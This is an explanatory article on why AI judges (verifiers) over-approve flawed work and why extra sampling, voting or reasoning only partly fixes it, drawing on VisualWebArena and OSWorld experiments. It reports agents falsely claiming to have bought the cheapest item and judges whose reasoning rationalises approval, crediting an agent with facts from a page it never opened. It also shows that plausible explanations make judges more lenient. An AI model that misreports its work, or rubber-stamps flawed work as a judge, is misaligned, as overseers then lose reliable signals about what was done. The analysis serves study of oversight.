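# Why more sampling or reasoning does not stop AI judges from approving flawed work

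## What an AI judge does, and what over-approval and extra compute mean

An AI judge, which many papers call a verifier, is a language model that reads a task and an attempt at it and decides whether the attempt is correct. The model or agent that made the attempt is called the generator. Developers rely on judges because models produce work much faster than people can check it. Judges score benchmarks, select examples for further training, supply rewards in reinforcement learning and supervise agents while they work. Most of these uses depend on the judge rejecting flawed work. If it approves flawed work, bad examples enter the training set, and an agent that has gone wrong gets no signal to try again.

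Over-approval means accepting flawed work much more often than rejecting correct work. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, studied it in multimodal models, which take images as well as text, and named it agreement bias. One of their cases comes from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 tasks on simulated websites. A user asks an agent to buy the cheapest deodorant in a given category with the word "killer" on the packaging. The agent searches for "deodorant killer", puts the first result in the cart and stops without comparing prices or checking out.

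The judge then received the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's actions and the screenshots it saw. The prompt required step-by-step reasoning and one of three labels (success, partial success or failure). Only success counts as approval. The judge wrote that the agent had added the cheapest matching deodorant to the cart and had "completed all necessary steps", and it chose success. The screenshots don't show that the deodorant was the cheapest. A second judge, using a rubric written for this kind of benchmark, also approved. That rubric includes a warning that an agent asked for the top-searched items in a shop has probably failed if it never sorted them.

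A judge's measured accuracy depends heavily on the reference researchers score it against, as a similar case shows. Another agent, asked for the cheapest canvas print with grapes, also took the first search result, but this one completed the purchase. The judge approved the run, which also passed the benchmark's own checking script, a set of fixed rules applied to part of the final state. The statistics therefore count the approval as correct, although the agent never checked whether the print was the cheapest. Andrade and colleagues repaired many faults in the scripts, and the revised versions agreed with human labels on 98% of an outside set of trajectories, but the reference still contains some lenient passes.

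### Counting a judge's errors

Researchers measure a judge by running it on work they already know to be correct or flawed. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct work that the judge approves. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of flawed work that it rejects. The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed work that it approves, or 1 minus TNR.

Andrade and colleagues also report a signed bias, which is the judge's verdict (1 for approval, 0 for rejection) minus the true outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over all trajectories. A wrongful approval counts as +1 and a wrongful rejection as −1, so a positive bias means the judge approves more work than it should.

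Their VisualWebArena agent succeeded on 47% of tasks. Their baseline judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with an instruction to reason step by step, had a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 47%. For 100 trajectories, rounded to whole numbers, those rates give:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trajectories | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Flawed trajectories | 28 | 25 | 53 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

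The judge is right on 42 + 25 = 67 trajectories. Someone who saw only that 67% accuracy might take it for a mediocre but usable checker. Yet it approves 28 of the 53 flawed trajectories, which is more than half, and a coin toss would catch slightly more of them. The signed bias is (28 − 5)/100, or +23 points, so anyone using this judge to estimate the agent's success rate would report 70% instead of 47%. (The published figures for this judge are 65% accuracy and a bias of +26, somewhat worse than the rounded rates imply. Rounding alone does not close the gap.)

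An approval is also less trustworthy when less of the incoming work is good. In the table, 42 of 70 approvals (60%) are deserved. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, the same judge had a TPR of 97%, a TNR of 63% and an accuracy of 71%, all higher than before. But the agent succeeded only 22% of the time. Out of every 100 trajectories, the judge would approve about 21 of the 22 correct ones and 29 of the 78 flawed ones, so more than half of its approvals would be wrong.

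Accuracy also misleads because two parties who both often say "yes" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. For the table above, kappa is about 0.36. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found kappa 33 to 41 points below raw agreement on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat questions.

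### Discrimination and threshold

A judge may approve flawed work because it cannot tell flawed work from correct work, or because it can tell them apart but needs little evidence to approve. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Psychologists developed the theory to describe perceptual decisions under uncertainty, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies it to language models answering factual questions.

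Suppose that each piece of work gives the judge some amount of evidence in its favour, expressed as a single number. Correct pieces tend to produce higher numbers than flawed ones, but the two bell curves overlap. The judge approves whenever the number exceeds a threshold. Discrimination, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for curves of equal spread. With approval as the "yes" response they become:

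d′ = z(TPR) − z(1 − TNR)

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(1 − TNR)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. A negative c means the judge is lenient.

For the judge in the table, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.53) is 0.08, so d′ is about 1.2 and c is about −0.68. If someone could move this judge's threshold to the midpoint without changing its discrimination, it would approve 73% of correct work and reject 73% of flawed work. Wrongful approvals would fall from 28 to about half that, and wrongful rejections would rise from 5 to about 13.

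The OSWorld rates show the difference between discrimination and leniency more clearly. They give a d′ of about 2.2, so the judge told good trajectories from bad ones far better there. But its criterion was about −0.8, at least as lenient as before, and it still approved 37% of the failures. A neutral threshold would have led it to approve about 87% of the good trajectories and reject about 87% of the bad ones. These figures are idealised because they assume the two curves have equal spread, which a single pair of rates cannot confirm.

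Experiments have moved the threshold without a clear change in discrimination. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges an image, a question about it and a candidate answer, and varied only the explanation attached to the answer. With no explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. Plausible explanations cut that by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Rejection of correct answers fell almost as much, so accuracy dropped by less than 2 points and would barely have revealed the shift. The average criterion moved by about 0.4 towards acceptance, while average d′ showed no clear change. Generic filler in place of an explanation made the judges slightly more likely to reject answers, which suggests that the plausible explanations increased acceptance because they supported the specific answer.

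Over-approval is common but not a fixed property of judges, because their threshold for approval can also shift toward rejecting correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five judges checked restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria and a set of reviews. Some recommendations came with an account of how carefully the assistant had checked them. The judges caught at least 99% of the planted errors throughout, partly because the review that exposed each error was always in view. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible judge went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. The rejection rates of two frontier models from Anthropic barely changed.

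Nor does a more lenient threshold always do harm. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three models check mathematical solutions after each had audited and repaired a different one. The criterion shifted towards leniency in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording, with no detectable gain in d′. For one of the models they inspected 50 objections to correct solutions by hand and found 82% of them simply wrong, so fewer objections were an improvement. (Vocabulary differs between these papers. For Mazaheri and Mazaheri and for Chen and colleagues a "false alarm" is a wrongful rejection. For Cai and colleagues it is a wrongful approval.)

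### Spending more compute on the judge

Test-time scaling means using more computation when running a model, without retraining it. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, divide the methods into extending one line of reasoning, sampling many finished outputs and combining them, and searching over unfinished ones. An AI judge's output is a verdict, and practitioners can use more computation to produce it in several ways.

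The simplest way to add compute is longer reasoning. A prompt can ask the judge to think step by step before it answers, or the developer can choose a model trained to reason and raise its thinking budget. A cruder technique, budget forcing, suppresses the marker that would end the output, so the model keeps going. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) applies budget forcing to verifiers of web-search agents, and also tries running several verifiers in parallel and allowing more tool calls. Unlike the other options, tools can bring in facts that neither the model nor the trajectory contains, for instance through a web search.

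To get repeated verdicts, a system asks the same judge about the same work several times, with some randomness in the sampling, then takes a majority vote or averages the scores. Andrade and colleagues tested voting with eight verdicts per trajectory, as part of a wider study of a single judge under added compute. According to *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), this self-voting mainly reduces sampling noise. A panel calls different models instead, in the hope that they make different mistakes.

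The last option is to split the question "is this correct?" into narrower ones, such as whether the agent sorted by price and whether it completed the checkout. The judge can answer them all in one call, which is cheaper, or each in a separate call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for its main results to avoid halo effects, in which the judge's impression of one quality affects its rating of another.

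Systems often combine these methods. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, average a trajectory's score over several criteria and several repeated evaluations. Within each evaluation, they also average over the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, whereas an ordinary judge would report only the most likely score. Using these probabilities extracts more information from each evaluation without another model call.

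All of this is different from generating more candidate answers for a fixed judge to choose among, although papers call both test-time scaling. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) treats the number of responses sampled per problem and the number of verification scores averaged per response as separate settings. Its experiments used 200 solutions per question and 50 scores per solution. The final accuracy of such a system can rise without any improvement in the judge, because a larger pool of answers is more likely to contain a correct one.

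With a fixed judge, however, a larger pool helps only up to a point, which Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives exactly. Let the generator solve a given task with probability p on each independent attempt. An attempt is both correct and acceptable to the judge with probability a = TPR × p. The judge accepts an attempt of either kind with probability s = a + (1 − TNR)(1 − p). If the system submits a random choice from the accepted attempts, and counts a failure when there are none, its chance of success after N attempts is

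(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, leaving a/s, the judge's precision, or the share of its approvals that are deserved. On a task with p = 0.47, four attempts give a 92% chance that at least one is correct. With the judge from the table, the chance of submitting a correct one is 60%, and further attempts add almost nothing. Moving this judge's threshold to the neutral point would raise the ceiling to about 70% without any new candidates. Other ways of selecting an answer also stop improving with more samples. Iyengar shows that on MATH, a set of competition problems, the chance that at least one Llama-3-8B-Instruct sample is correct reaches 98%, while the most common answer among the samples stays right only about 43% of the time.

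### Over-approval and other biases of judges

Researchers have found several other biases in AI judges, and fixing one may not fix the others. Position bias is when a judge comparing two answers favours one because of its place in the prompt. Swapping the order reveals it. Over-approval can occur even when a judge assesses a single piece of work. Length bias is when a judge rates longer answers higher regardless of their quality. Norman and colleagues found that this bias was small in all 21 of their judges, below 0.011 on their measure, though they used only one rubric and only pairwise comparisons.

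Judges may also favour text that the same model wrote, a tendency that is studied separately and has its own proposed causes. It can add to over-approval but does not account for all of it. In Andrade and colleagues' study, the judges saw screenshots and actions but none of the agent's prose, and they also over-approved agents built on other companies' models. Shuffling and rewording the labels did not remove the pattern either.

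A consistent judge can still have any of these biases. Norman and colleagues found severe position bias in two commercially used judges whose repeat reliability was above 0.95. Asking either judge the same question again would mostly produce the same verdict, with the same bias.

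## What averaging many verdicts removes and what it leaves

An AI judge whose output is partly random can approve a piece of work on one run and reject it on the next. Let q be the chance that it approves a particular piece. A perfect judge would have q = 1 for every correct piece and q = 0 for every flawed one. Real judges fall in between, and q varies from piece to piece. The same judge might approve one flawed piece on nearly every run and another on one run in five.

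Suppose a system asks the judge K times about one flawed piece, with every run independent of the others, and computes the vote share, the fraction of verdicts that approve. On average the vote share equals q, whatever K is. Its variance is q(1 − q)/K, so the average of nine verdicts has a ninth of the variance of a single one. The right answer for a flawed piece is 0, and the expected squared distance from it is

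q² + q(1 − q)/K.

The q² term is the squared bias, and it does not depend on K. With q = 0.6, the expected squared error is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60 for one verdict and 0.36 + 0.03 = 0.39 for nine. No number of verdicts can bring it below 0.36, because averaging more verdicts gives a more precise estimate of the judge's tendency on an item but does not change that tendency.

The same holds for a whole set of work. The Gemini judge from the VisualWebArena example estimated the agent's success rate at 70% instead of 47%. Averaging many verdicts on each trajectory would make that estimate steadier but leave it at 70%.

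Averaging helps more when a system only needs to rank pieces of work. If a judge scores every trajectory two points too high, the error cancels when the system compares two of them, and only noise can put them in the wrong order. Kwok and colleagues use averaged scores this way, to pick the best of several trajectories, and they describe repeated evaluation as a way to reduce variance. But a bias specific to one item doesn't cancel. If the judge finds one flawed trajectory unusually convincing, the averaged scores will consistently rank it too high.

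### Majority votes

Most systems that collect repeated verdicts take a majority vote, which approves the work if more than half the verdicts do. With an odd number K of independent verdicts, the chance of that is

Σ C(K, j) q^j (1 − q)^(K − j), summed over every j greater than K/2,

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose which j verdicts approve. If q is 0.6 for a flawed item, a single verdict wrongly approves it 60% of the time. Nine votes raise that to 73%, 25 votes to 85% and 101 votes to 98%. If q is 0.4, the same numbers of votes lower the chance of wrongful approval from 40% to 27%, 15% and 2%. The vote pushes each item towards whichever verdict was already more likely.

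Suppose half the flawed items have q = 0.6 and the other half q = 0.4. A single verdict rejects 50% of the flawed work. Nine votes reject 27% of the first half and 73% of the second, which is still 50% overall, and the total stays there however many votes the system takes. More votes do change how the errors are spread. A single verdict approves each flawed item 40% or 60% of the time, while a majority of many votes approves the items with q = 0.6 nearly every time and rarely approves the rest.

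Iyengar proves that as the number of votes grows, TNR approaches the share of flawed items whose q is below one half, and TPR approaches the share of correct items whose q is above one half. Any item at exactly one half remains a coin toss. A judge's average error rate therefore does not determine how voting will change that rate. The table below compares three imaginary judges that all have the Gemini judge's single-verdict TNR of 47% and differ only in how q is spread across the flawed items.

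| Approval chance q across flawed items | TNR, one verdict | TNR, nine votes | TNR, limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 on every item | 47% | 43% | 0% |
| 1 on 53% of items, 0 on the rest | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 0.95 on 30% of items, 0.35 on the rest | 47% | 58% | 70% |

The judge in the top row is slightly more likely to approve than to reject every flawed item, so voting eventually approves them all. The judge in the middle row gives an item the same verdict every time, so voting changes nothing. Voting helps the judge in the bottom row a good deal, because most flawed items get past it only sometimes, but voting can't catch the 30% that almost always do. A developer who wants to know which row a real judge resembles has to collect several verdicts on each of a set of items known to be flawed, because one verdict per item can't distinguish the rows.

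### Condorcet's theorem and correlated votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem that gives a mathematical reason to expect better decisions from more votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls it the first and simplest of its kind. It applies to a group that chooses between two possible answers by majority vote, and it assumes that the voters are independent and all have the same chance of being right. If that chance is better than one half, a larger group (of odd size) is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as it grows. If each voter is worse than chance, adding voters makes the group less likely to be right, and its chance approaches 0.

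Repeated verdicts from one judge on one item satisfy the independence condition, since each run draws fresh randomness, but they fail the competence condition when the judge is wrong more often than right. If the judge approves a flawed item with probability q = 0.6, it is right only 40% of the time, and majority voting lowers that further.

This is easy to miss because the judge may be better than chance overall. The Gemini judge was right on 67 of 100 trajectories. Nine independent voters who were each right 67% of the time would reach a correct majority about 86% of the time, and with enough voters they would approach certainty. But 67% is an average over easy and deceptive items. If we use it as each vote's chance of being right, we can't also treat the votes as independent, because they all respond to the same trajectory. If the first verdict was wrong, the item is probably deceptive,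 and the next verdict is more likely to be wrong too. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the competence and independence conditions are in fundamental tension in most theorems of this type.

With a panel of different models, it is more natural to describe shared mistakes as a correlation. Let r be the average correlation between two judges' errors across items. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes give no information about the other's and 1 if they always make mistakes together. When k judges have errors of equal variance, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times that of a single judge. For independent judges the factor would be 1/k. In terms of variance, then, the panel is worth

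k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. This is the Kish formula, named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish. As k grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. At r = 0.1, nine judges are worth five independent votes, and no panel can be worth more than ten. At r = 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8 votes and the ceiling is two. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to a panel of nine AI judges and measured about the number of effective votes in the title.

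Effective votes measure only variance, so they can be a misleading guide to accuracy. The three imaginary judges in the table illustrate this, if r now stands for the correlation between two verdicts from the same judge on the flawed items. In the middle row r is 1, so any number of verdicts counts as one effective vote. In the bottom row r is about 0.3, which caps the number of effective votes at a little over three. In the top row every item has the same q, so r is 0 and the number of effective votes grows without limit. Yet that judge's TNR falls to zero, because low correlation helps only when a verdict is more likely to be right than wrong on most items.

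### More candidates under a lenient judge

A system can also spend its compute on more attempts at the task and submit the first one that the judge accepts. With p again the chance that an attempt is correct, the chance that the accepted answer is correct equals the judge's precision, the ceiling a/s in Iyengar's formula. Written out in full, that is

TPR × p / [TPR × p + (1 − TNR)(1 − p)].

For the Gemini judge (TPR 90%, TNR 47%, p = 0.47), an accepted answer has a 60% chance of being correct, regardless of the number of attempts. More attempts only raise the chance that the judge accepts something.

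A lenient judge also leaves most of the allowed attempts unused when the limit is high. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the average number of attempts needed for an acceptance as 1 divided by the denominator of the formula above. For the Gemini judge that is 1.4, so a system allowed a hundred attempts per task would usually stop after one or two.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measure a judge's usefulness by its "verifier gain", which is the judge's precision minus the generator's own accuracy. Here it is 60 − 47 = 13 points. A judge that approved everything would have a gain of zero, although its TPR would be perfect. To test whether the measure predicts real results, they paired 12 models in every combination of generator and judge and let each generator try up to ten times per problem. Predicted and actual gains correlated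 much more strongly at ten attempts than at three, as expected for a measure that describes the limit of many attempts.

The 60% figure depends on the simplifying assumptions that attempts are independent and that every task has the same p, TPR and TNR. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which lowers the ceiling. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with p = 0.84, and half are hard, with p = 0.10, so the average is still 0.47. With the same judge, the accepted answer is correct 90% of the time on easy tasks and 16% of the time on hard ones. The overall ceiling is then 53%, only 6 points above what the generator achieves without a judge.

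When tasks vary in difficulty, late acceptances are also less reliable than early ones. In the same example, 60% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are correct. By the fourth attempt, the system has finished most of the easy tasks and nearly all the remaining ones are hard, so only 21% of the answers accepted at that point are correct.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this effect in code generation. Its verifier was a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code and check its output, rather than an AI judge. The study used the ordinary tests of HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, to accept or reject each attempt, and a much larger set of hidden tests to establish whether the attempt was correct. The ordinary tests rejected no correct code, so all their errors were wrongful approvals. The share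 of wrongful approvals rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks quickly and the remaining tasks were more prone to wrongful approvals.

They then asked how many attempts a developer should allow if a wrong program does damage. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed the tests lost between 0 and 8 points depending on the chosen penalty, and finding no passing program scored 0. No points were deducted for extra attempts. With a 4-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models whose curves they compared. With a small penalty, the best limit was considerably higher for some model families. With a high enough penalty, it was zero, meaning the developer would do better not to use the model at all.

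Precision also limits how far sampling can make up for a weak generator. If a strong model's single attempt is correct more often than a weak model's accepted attempts, the weak model cannot catch up, however many attempts it samples. Stroebl and colleagues found that this was true of several models compared with GPT-4o.

A stronger generator can nevertheless lower the verifier's TNR. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the ordinary tests passed 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. A TNR measured on one generator's work may therefore not hold for another's. This result is compatible with the finding that weak models have lower precision, because GPT-4o writes few wrong programs, and even if many of them pass, they make up a small share of all passing programs.

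### Voting on each of many candidates

A system can combine the two uses of compute by drawing many candidates and taking a majority vote on each. Voting may raise both TPR and the false acceptance rate. Iyengar shows that, on a given task, voting lowers the precision ceiling exactly when it raises the false acceptance rate by a larger factor than TPR.

In one of his constructed examples, 60% of wrong answers have q = 0.75 and the rest have q = 0.05. Unlimited voting raises the false acceptance rate from 47% to 60%. If the judge always accepts 90% of correct answers and always rejects the other 10%, voting can't improve its TPR, and with p = 0.4 the precision ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. But if every correct answer has q = 0.6, voting raises TPR from 60% to 100%, and the precision ceiling rises from 46% to 53% even though wrongful approvals increase by the same amount as before.

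Iyengar used published verdicts from eight AI judges to check which case applies in practice. Each "call" went to one of the eight at random, and the system took the majority of nine calls. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, voting raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, so wrongful approvals grew proportionally more. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers had approval from at least six of the eight judges, so those answers usually won the vote. The system's final accuracy changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points.

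Voting helped more on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where it cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised the acceptance of correct ones. With 64 candidates per question, judging each candidate nine times instead of once raised final accuracy by 4.8 points. The judges and voting rule were the same as on the other benchmark, where voting made almost no difference. The limit for majority votes would lead us to expect this contrast if the two benchmarks differ in how q is spread.

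On GPQA, a forecast that pooled the judges' acceptance rates across questions also predicted a gain of 10.0 points, about twice the real one. When Iyengar kept each question's candidates and acceptance rates together, the forecast was 4.6 points. The pooled forecast was too high because it ignored the relationship between how hard a question was and how well the judges did on it.

### Selecting by score

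A judge that gives a score instead of a plain verdict lets the developer choose how strict to be. The possible choices form a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots TPR against the false acceptance rate as the threshold moves. At the strictest end, near the origin, the judge accepts almost nothing. At the most lenient end it accepts everything and both rates are 1. (The vote share can serve as such a score, with a pass mark other than one half.)

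Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a given question, this curve and p together determine the accuracy of two common selection methods. In rejection sampling, the system draws answers until one scores above the threshold. In best-of-N, it draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. If the curve starts at the origin, both methods approach the same accuracy as compute grows, with rejection sampling spending it on a stricter threshold and best-of-N on more candidates. That accuracy is

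m × p / (m × p + 1 − p),

where m is the slope of the curve at the origin. The slope compares how often correct and flawed answers receive the very highest scores. If correct answers are ten times as likely as flawed ones to do so, and p is 0.47, accuracy approaches 90%. A judge that can only approve or reject effectively has a straight line from the origin to its one pair of rates. For the Gemini judge the slope of that line is 0.90/0.53, or 1.7, which gives 60% again.

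So a judge with the same overall leniency could support much better selection if its top scores were reliable. In the ideal case, some threshold lets through a few correct answers and no flawed ones, and the system reaches 100% accuracy by sampling until an answer passes. With a large budget, best-of-N and rejection sampling depend little on how the judge treats mediocre answers.

This makes results at small budgets a poor guide to larger ones, since the early gains depend on the opposite end of the curve, where the judge filters out only the worst answers. Dorner and colleagues show that two judges can perform identically up to any chosen budget and then diverge, with one reaching perfect accuracy while the other stops improving. They saw a milder version of this divergence on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Qwen3-1.7B generated the answers. The judges reasoned before scoring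 each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores over five runs. Judges with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same results at low compute, with a clear gap only at higher compute.

### Whether an imperfect judge implies a best number of samples

In the accept-or-reject setting with fixed rates, further attempts eventually stop helping, but they never reduce the chance of submitting a correct answer. Stroebl and colleagues found a finite optimal number of attempts because wrong answers carried a penalty and the hard tasks remained until last. For best-of-N without a penalty, Dorner and colleagues show that more candidates can reduce accuracy on a question only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that over some range of scores, a higher-scoring answer is less likely to be correct.

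In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) study the question in a setting where answers are numbers that can be wrong by varying amounts. The generator, a statistical model trained on noisy data, draws k guesses from a bell curve. The judge gives higher scores to guesses closer to its reference number, which may differ from the true answer. A temperature setting determines how strongly selection favours the highest score. At zero temperature, the system always selects the top-scoring guess, which is best-of-k.

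A simple case shows why the size of the judge's error matters. Suppose the true answer is 0.5 and the generator's guesses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single guess then has an expected squared error of 1.25. If the judge picks the guess nearest 0.8, the squared error approaches 0.09 as the number of guesses grows, which is far better than a single guess despite the judge's mistake. Now suppose the judge picks the guess nearest 2. With two guesses, this moves the selection in the right direction and reduces the expected squared error to about 0.7. With many guesses, the selection overshoots the true answer and ends up close to 2, where the squared error is 2.25, so this system does best with a small number of samples.

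Halder and Pehlevan derive the same pattern for their full model. Error falls steadily as the number of samples, k, increases if the judge's target is close enough to the truth, but if the target is far away, error falls at first and then rises, so there is a finite best k. The region in which more samples always help shrinks as selection becomes stricter, so a badly mistaken judge does less harm if the system follows its scores less closely. With a perfect judge and best-of-k selection, error falls in proportion to 1/k².

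When selection is soft, an imperfect judge can do slightly better than a perfect one if its error happens to offset the generator's. The generator's average guess falls short of the truth, and soft selection corrects only part of the shortfall. A judge whose target lies a little beyond the truth therefore pulls the selected guess closer to the truth than a perfect judge would.

The argument does not depend on bell curves. In slides for the same work, Halder and Pehlevan give a more general condition: weak selection, in which scores only slightly alter the choice, helps if higher scores tend to go with smaller errors. The best number of samples can be finite if the worst answers also have the scores furthest from the average, because strong selection then amplifies the judge's mistakes.

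Halder and Pehlevan also tested the idea on language models, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer GSM8K questions. When Mistral-7B-Instruct scored the answers using a simple prompt, error fell to a minimum and then rose as more samples were added. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a specialised model that checks each step of a solution, error fell almost continuously. They treat these experiments as qualitative support for the theory, since its parameters have no direct counterpart in a language model.

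## Experiments that gave a single judge more compute

Whether voting helps depends on how a judge's chance of approving flawed work varies from one piece to the next, which has to be measured. For judges of AI agents, the most detailed measurements come from Andrade and colleagues, who named agreement bias in a study released in July 2025 and published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They tried voting, longer reasoning and web search with the same judge on the same trajectories, so the methods can be compared directly.

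The study covers about 1,300 trajectories. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash produced those on VisualWebArena, and UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialised in operating graphical interfaces, produced those on OSWorld. Andrade and colleagues wanted capable agents because weak ones fail in obvious ways, such as looping forever or stopping at an error page, which makes any judge look good. For the same reason, they fixed bugs in the simulated websites, including drop-down menus that agents couldn't click.

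Andrade and colleagues also had to repair the scripts that decide whether a run succeeded. On an outside set of human-labelled trajectories, the original VisualWebArena scripts matched the human labels 85% of the time and passed only 58% of the runs labelled successful. The researchers fixed only errors that required no judgement call. Some scripts misread punctuation or number formats, and some required a step that the task never mentioned. Others were too lenient. For example, when a task asked the agent to subscribe to forums and no forum matched the description, an agent that did nothing could pass. The repaired scripts passed 92% of the runs labelled successful and none of those labelled failures.

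### Voting, thinking and web search

Andrade and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge in their main comparison. The baseline was a single verdict after step-by-step reasoning, at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from the output. To test voting, they drew eight verdicts per trajectory at a temperature of 1.5, which makes the output much more varied, and took the most frequent label. To test thinking, they turned on the model's built-in reasoning with the largest available budget. All figures are percentages.

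| Procedure | VisualWebArena TPR | VisualWebArena TNR | OSWorld TPR | OSWorld TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, no written reasoning | 91 | 44 | 97 | 60 |
| Step-by-step prompting | 90 | 47 | 97 | 63 |
| Step-by-step prompting, majority of eight | 92 | 48 | 97 | 62 |
| Thinking | 90 | 55 | 95 | 73 |
| Thinking, majority of eight | 91 | 55 | 95 | 71 |

Adding a vote to step-by-step prompting took eight times the compute and changed TNR by only about one point on each benchmark. The judge caught around five more failed runs on VisualWebArena and around three fewer on OSWorld. Thinking did considerably better, reducing wrongful approvals by 15% on VisualWebArena and 27% on OSWorld compared with step-by-step prompting. But the thinking judge still approved 45% of the failed runs on VisualWebArena and 27% on OSWorld.

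Andrade and colleagues describe agreement bias as "resilient to test-time scaling". The table supports this for repeated sampling, which had almost no effect, but only partly for reasoning, which reduced the bias but left much of it in place. The reasoning comparison has only two settings, thinking off and thinking at its maximum, so it can't show whether the benefit levelled off before the maximum.

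The signal detection formulas give a rough estimate of how thinking changed the judge. On VisualWebArena, d′ rose from about 1.2 to 1.4 and the criterion moved from −0.68 to −0.58, so the judge became slightly better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones and slightly less lenient. On OSWorld, d′ barely changed (2.2 to 2.3) while the criterion moved from −0.77 to −0.52, so most of the improvement there seems to come from a stricter threshold. I would not rely heavily on the OSWorld figures, because they depend on a TPR that fell by only one or two trajectories.

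The web-search test covered only VisualWebArena. Without thinking, the judge's TNR was 44% with search and 47% without it. With thinking, search raised TNR from 55% to 61%, but TPR fell from 90% to 73% and accuracy dropped by three points. The judge became worse at telling good runs from bad (d′ fell from 1.4 to about 0.9) and less likely to approve runs in general (its criterion moved most of the way to neutral). One likely reason is that the open web has no record of what a simulated shop stocks or what the agent did there.

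### Why eight votes changed so little

Andrade and colleagues also counted how often individual verdicts were right. On VisualWebArena, they sampled 7,280 verdicts, eight for each run. Verdicts on successful runs were right 91% of the time, and verdicts on failed runs 48% of the time. They explain that the result was weak because a vote returns the most common verdict, and on failed runs the correct verdict was no more common than the wrong one.

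That is only part of the explanation, because two judges with the same average can get very different results from voting. On VisualWebArena, the vote caught 48% of failures, the same as the average for single samples. Either voting's corrections on some trajectories must have roughly offset the errors it entrenched on others, or the judge gave most trajectories nearly the same verdict every time.

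On OSWorld, the sampled verdicts on failed runs were right 56% of the time without thinking and 65% with it, while the votes caught 62% and 71% of those runs. The count of eight samples per trajectory suggests that these are the same samples that went into the votes. If so, voting gained six points over an average sample in both cases. A single verdict at temperature zero still did slightly better than the vote, catching 63% and 73%. The high temperature made individual verdicts worse, and voting recovered most of the loss. Comparing a vote with the average of its own samples could therefore show a clear gain here, while comparing it with the judge's ordinary output would show none.

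The vote shares contained some information that the majority rule discarded. A pass mark fitted to labelled trajectories caught more failures than the majority rule did, but it also wrongly rejected more successful trajectories.

### Reasoning that argues for approval

Some of the judges' written reasoning reads like a defence of the agent. In one VisualWebArena task, a user wanted the least expensive red blanket. The agent searched for "red blanket", added the first result to the cart and said it had added the cheapest one. A judge using the benchmark-specific rubric called this claim misleading because the agent had never compared prices. The judge then noted that the cart contained a red blanket and marked the task a success.

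In another task, the user asked for the location given in a listing whose picture showed a Black Friday logo. The agent named a neighbourhood in Washington, D.C., at its first step, without opening a listing. The judge wrote that the location would be available on the product page, and in the next sentence credited the agent with the location "given on the product page", which nobody had opened. More thought about the same screenshot could not have confirmed the answer, and the judge should have found that the trajectory contained no support for it.

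Andrade and colleagues see such rationalisation as a reason for the bias. It would also explain why resampling helps little, since all eight samples may defend the same mistake. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. Written reasoning can't be the main source of the leniency, because the judge was slightly more lenient without it (a TNR of 44% on VisualWebArena, against 47% with reasoning). It seems more likely that the model already leans towards approval and that its reasoning often follows that leaning.

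### Other judges and other answer scales

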